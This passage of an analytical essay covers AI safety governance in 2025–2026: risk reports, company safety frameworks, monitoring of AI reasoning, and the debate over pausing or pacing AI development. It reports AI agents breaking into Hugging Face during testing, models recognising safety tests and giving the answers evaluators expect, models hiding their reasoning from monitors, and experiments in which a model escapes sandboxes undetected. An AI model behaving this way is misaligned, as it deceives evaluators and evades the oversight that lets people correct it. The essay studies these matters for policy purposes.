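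The original lists placed 65 percent of the risks after release and only 10 percent before it, yet the July break-in and the accident at AISI both happened during testing. In 2025, a year before the break-in, the compilers did add a heading for risks from several interacting AI systems. They did not estimate how likely each risk is.

Incident databases record what has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from the public, while the OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up from 149 the year before. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists became more interested in it. Without knowing how much people used each system, nobody can turn these counts into rates. The databases are more useful for showing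 that a type of failure happens in practice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tries to weigh the evidence as well as list the dangers. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the series. More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to this second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

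The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but remained unreliable in some simpler tasks. It divided the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, such as lost jobs. In 2025 several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release was getting harder because models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, and good results often failed to predict how useful or safe a model would be after release.

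The report recommends no policies. Its purpose is to give governments a common body of evidence, and the choice between safeguards and faster progress depends on values as well as facts. It would also have been difficult to write recommendations that advisers from 29 countries could all accept. The US Office of Technology Assessment avoided recommendations for similar reasons, and it too depended on politicians to act on its findings.

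An annual report also goes out of date quickly in this field. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. By late August, OpenAI had written that existing models were capable enough to make "loss-of-control incidents" possible.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Unlike registers and reports, company safety frameworks state in advance what the company will do if it finds a given hazard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".

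For cyberattacks, a model reaches the High threshold if it could carry out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems that society depends on. OpenAI first runs automated tests, such as having the model try to break into a practice system. If the results suggest that the model may be near a threshold, specialists examine it more closely. An internal safety group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

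A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security to stop thieves from copying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that are good enough.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming Astra models might have Critical abilities in cyberattacks, and paused some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it halted two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Much of its other research on Astra and cyberattacks was to stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. A finding had led to a conditional moratorium inside one company, even though this set back the company's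 own work. The break-in a few weeks earlier must have made the decision easier, so this was not a pure test of the framework.

The same episode exposed a gap in the framework. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, as virologists have long known, but for a High model the framework concentrated on making the model safe before release. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still finding out what they could do.

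Even where safeguards apply, they can fail. In December 2025 AISI reported that its experts needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but the experts still got round the safeguards of every system they tested.

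A more basic objection is that the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so competition could still weaken them. Outside testers could provide a check, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are making their work harder.

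### Models that recognise tests

Frameworks depend on tests, which work only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 3 percent of real tasks, and its developer will release it only if the rate is below 1 percent. If the model recognises 70 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will observe a rate of

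3% × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9%

and approve it. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. Nor would it help to reweight the results, as one can for a mixture of languages, because the model is responding to something that tests have and real tasks lack.

Developers therefore also monitor models while they work. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read that text for signs of trouble. In December 2026 AISI warned that this monitoring was becoming less dependable. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The paper behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

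A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. It is unknown how often they do this without being told to.

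In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring is still well worth having despite these results, but AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

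OpenAI expects the same trend. Its study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic training improves, and that some later stages of training can make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers used imperfect proxies for monitorability but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. That is awkward for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and greatly extended this kind of monitoring after the break-in.

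In this case, at least, AISI identified the hazard before most of the damage occurred. After interviewing 25 experts, it predicted the decline in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), and it had measurements seven months later. Developers can still avoid the design and training changes that would do most to hide a model's reasoning, but some of those changes also make models more capable, and competitors may adopt them.

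### Can a hazard map give cover?

Some critics think this documentation helps companies keep developing AI. A company that writes at length about the dangers of its AI looks responsible, and a government may conclude that the company is handling them well. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online version of METR's report, made this kind of complaint about the investigation of the break-in, accusing OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

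METR states that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air crash investigators, by contrast, do not need an airline's goodwill to be let in next time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for deeper independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months.

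The reply is that companies would probably keep developing AI without the documents too, and their critics would know less. Outsiders know about the warning signs in May mainly because OpenAI published them. People who want AI development halted also rely heavily on evidence from evaluators and companies.

Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on whether a document commits anyone to anything. A threshold with a stated consequence gives a developer a reason to stop that a list of 1,600 risks does not, particularly if outsiders can check whether the developer has crossed it. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed by this standard, since it did not pause in response to the signs in May but made a costly pause in response to the finding about Astra. It has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts from its monitors, and now expects staff who receive one to pause the activity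 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

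## Stopping or slowing AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, even people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom proposed building it more slowly. OpenAI paused part of its work in August 2026, after outsiders had spent more than three years urging AI companies to do so. By December 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist had both called for limits on how fast their industry moves, though Amodei still opposes a halt.

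### Grace's essay and two open letters

Katja Grace, who had studied the Asilomar conference, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. She had noticed that people in her field would plan to build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but thought it unrealistic to ask anyone to slow down. She argued that researchers could turn down projects or hold back results, and governments could regulate. Each of these steps would delay AI a little without requiring a world government or everyone's agreement. Societies had already held back human cloning, nuclear power and many other technologies.

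She also disputed the idea that a race forces every developer to hurry. Unlike an ordinary arms race, a race to build AI that nobody can control ends in disaster even for the winner. In an invented example, a careful developer's AI has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30 percent chance. If the careful developer wins, the danger falls by only five percentage points, and even that gain disappears if hurrying raises its own risk to 30 percent. The essay made a good case for taking a slowdown seriously, but it did not show that one would last.

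In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The institute proposed that developers use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed the letter.

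No leading company announced a pause in response. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He had a point, because developers learn how powerful a model is only after training it, and the letter gave no measure, such as the amount of computing, that anyone could check beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

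The letter helped make the subject respectable. In May 2023 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. The companies accepted that the hazard might be enormous, and they offered to map it while they continued developing AI.

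In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies did. The statement did not seek to restrict most existing AI, which made it easier to support than the 2023 letter, but it did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed.

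### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello. He noted that AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. If institutions cannot speed up enough, the obvious alternative is to slow the technology, which he proposed on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

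The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work on site with roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export restrictions on AI chips. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

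By the end of the month, several technology executives, not only Amodei, had suggested that developers slow frontier work or risk losing control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on 29 September it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, instead stressed that trust and innovation do not conflict.

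### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. It declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then describes four layers of controls and audits:

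- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

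The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The accord is not legally binding. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements and says that companies "should" establish the four layers, although Webindia123 describes them as mandates. The companies commit themselves to the measures whether or not a law requires them, and the text allows that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that advertised an audit and then skipped it might face a complaint of deceiving its customers, but this would enforce the accord only indirectly.

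The wording is also weak because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could find that a feeble monitor works as designed. None of the four layers obliges a company to slow down. They also don't require that the outside evaluator have anything like an employee's access, which was the point of Amodei's first step.

Even so, the accord could have helped in a case like OpenAI's. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach an independent board committee, which executives would find harder to ignore. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought the companies were already "accepting responsibility"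 for safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for an American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as an early outline. The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agreed with much of the outline:

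| Principle | What companies would have to do | AI Futures Project's response |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Supports it |
| Testing and auditing | Submit frontier models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Supports it |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders on the premises roughly an employee's access, so that they can judge whether safeguards are adequate and work as described | Supports it |
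| A speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Promising, but too short |
| Pacing the frontier | Not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match | Would rather cap the computing used for AI research |

The rule on embedded evaluators goes further than the accord because the evaluators could call a safeguard inadequate even when it works as the company intended.

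The outline would also let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, even if the company only wants to train it or use it internally. This would cover accidents like the July break-in, which happened before release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than a company with a product to sell.

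Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every rule. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed and often exasperated commentary, the American blogger Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5, and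 lower scores usually indicate greater ability.

A number is easier to check than an argument that a model is safe, but developers can cheat on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter z. Suppose that one word in 50 contains a z and that a model with a perplexity of 5 gives all those words a chance of one in a million. Its measured perplexity rises to

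5^0.98 × 1,000,000^0.02 ≈ 6.4,

so it would satisfy a rule against going below 6, although it is nearly as useful as before. Pachocki himself pointed out that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and takes no account of improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues think such limits would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing.

### Six weeks' delay, or two to three days

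Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and weights are the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. The company has also paused model launches, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

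Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It also estimates that a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

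Sixty days is only about 43% longer than six weeks, so the length of the wait can't explain most of the difference. The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a single training run, while its researchers kept working with the models they had. A waiting period would apply to every new model and would interrupt the use of each model to speed up work on the next.

A simplified calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that a new model would make research g times as fast, but researchers have to use the old one for another w days. They get through w days' work at the old speed. With the new model they could have done that work in w/g days, so the wait has cost them

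w − w/g = w(1 − 1/g) days.

If the new model makes research only 6 percent faster, six weeks without it costs 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. The following numbers are also invented, chosen to give results close to the project's estimates:

| Delay | How much each new model speeds up research | Models affected | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 6% | 1 | 2.4 days |
| 60 days | 6% | 1 | 3.4 days |
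| 14 days | 20% | 6 | 14 days |
| 60 days | 20% | 6 | 60 days |
| 42 days | 100% | 1 | 21 days |

Used once on the same model, a 60-day wait would lose barely more time than Anthropic's delay. Repetition accounts for much of the gap, and so does timing, because later models are likely to speed up research more. The last row shows that an identical six-week delay would do far more at a stage when each new model doubled the speed of research. (The formula works only if each wait ends before the next model arrives.)

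Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. These figures come from the same model as Lifland's, so they do not independently confirm his. Lifland describes his own figures as highly uncertain and thinks the one for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait also generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

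If AI speeds up research less than the project expects, waiting periods will achieve less but will also be less necessary. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, which is fair because the rule has little effect until research speeds up.

A delay can also serve purposes other than postponement. Anthropic wanted better security before the model existed, and six weeks may be enough to close a serious gap even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

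### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei counts on a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits say they joined because of it, and the companies they turned down become interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, since rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards, which he thinks are still badly inadequate. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small.

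Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States cannot slow down for years and keep that lead, so if Lifland is right, Amodei's plan would bring the world to the dangerous stage slightly later, with the main problem still unsolved.

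Amodei can answer that his plan includes China. He calls for cooperation on safety and has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. His plan also keeps the export controls, which might lengthen the lead, and he supports three bills in Congress to tighten them. He expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, so a year of safety research might achieve more than it used to. His answer depends heavily on that expectation, and the July break-in is a reason to be cautious about it, since OpenAI's agents had far outrun the people supervising them.

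A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Suppose that better AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines. A one-year pause would then lose a million lives, although people could keep using the models they already had. If AI might also cause a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, the pause would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 8,000. This strongly favours a pause for anyone who thinks the danger is more than a few percent and that a pause would reduce it appreciably. But if less careful developers carried on, the pause might not reduce the danger at all, and the million lives would still be lost.

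Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. According to Basu, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A long pause would ruin that plan, while rules that Anthropic already follows would cost it less than its rivals. These incentives don't make Amodei's arguments wrong, and the company did give up six weeks for no obvious commercial reason. But they do make his promise to stop harder to rely on, because Anthropic would have to judge that it could no longer build AI safely just when admitting this would lose it the most money.

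### A pause, then a treaty

The AI Futures Project wants to pause research on improving AI as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and American negotiators would then push hard for an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume the research as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China by other means.

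The obvious danger is that China would use the pause to catch up. If the United States leads by nine months and China keeps up its present pace, a six-month pause would cut the lead to three months, and a twelve-month pause would put the United States three months behind. Arms treaties have often taken years to negotiate. China would also have less reason to sign one as its position improved, so pausing before a treaty in order to start talks might weaken the American position in them.

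Lifland's group would answer that the plan allows development to resume, and that a lead is useful only if somebody uses it for safety work. Chinese progress might also slow during a pause, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. And an action that involves a real sacrifice is more convincing than a speech. These points are reasonable, but resuming "as slowly as possible" without losing requires knowing accurately how far China has got. Politicians would also have to explain why they were resuming work on AI after just announcing that it was too dangerous to build.

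Verification is more promising for AI than it was for Drexler's microscopic replicators. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would rely on these constraints. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used in training, track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

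Better methods would gradually weaken such limits. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a developer could reach it with 1/32 as much, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to enforce, because researchers can test many ideas on a modest number of chips. A treaty based on counting chips might hold for several years, which is about what Lifland's group wants, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

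Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 and that there may be only 6 to 12 months left to begin a pause or very strict pacing. But he advises campaigners to try to persuade the companies and California, and to lobby Washington for these measures only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July break-in. Trump said on the day of the accord that he did not want to "stifle" AI. Without the federal government, an American pause would depend on several competing companies, each of which would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

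The AI Futures Project sells no AI, so a pause would cost it little. But it has a reputation to protect, because its members became famous for predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. The argument for pausing immediately depends on the same forecast.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption, shared by Amodei and Lifland's group, that superintelligence is approaching. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect this "normal" technology to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers to suit them, which took about 40 years.

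Because they expect this gradual spread, Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to notice harms and respond. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, by funding research on risks and collecting evidence on how people use AI and how it fails. They also want resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its cause. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and other protections that work whoever wrote the message.

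Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures, such as allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper, and in the meantime they concentrate power in a few firms. If the restrictions then fail, everyone else has had little practice in defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has a sound way to make such estimates. They would therefore reject the calculation about 8 billion lives, since nobody can show whether a pause would cut the danger by 1 in 8,000 or increase it.

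Their account of slow adoption fits hospitals and law firms better than AI companies. A company that builds a better model can use it in its own research the same week. Jurkovic cites a November 2026 report by METR on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and takes it to mean that AI is getting better at AI research faster than it did in *AI 2027*. The July break-in happened during testing, so it did not depend on adoption either.

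Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in shows the value of ordinary precautions, such as the monitoring that OpenAI left out of those tests. They could add that fast progress inside a laboratory doesn't give a system power in the world unless people connect it to things that matter, which governments can regulate. This is a good answer to the accidents of 2026, but it is weaker against a system that can break into other people's computers on its own, as these agents did. It also assumes that defences will improve as fast as attacks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would give defenders some of the time they need without licensing a few companies or banning anything permanently.

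The two men also have interests, though smaller than those of a company worth a trillion dollars. They wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil* and are publicly known for doubting claims made for AI, and academics like them benefit when governments pay for evidence and companies release their models openly. They also criticised the pause letter in 2023 for drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They agree with Amodei and Lifland that companies should report serious incidents.
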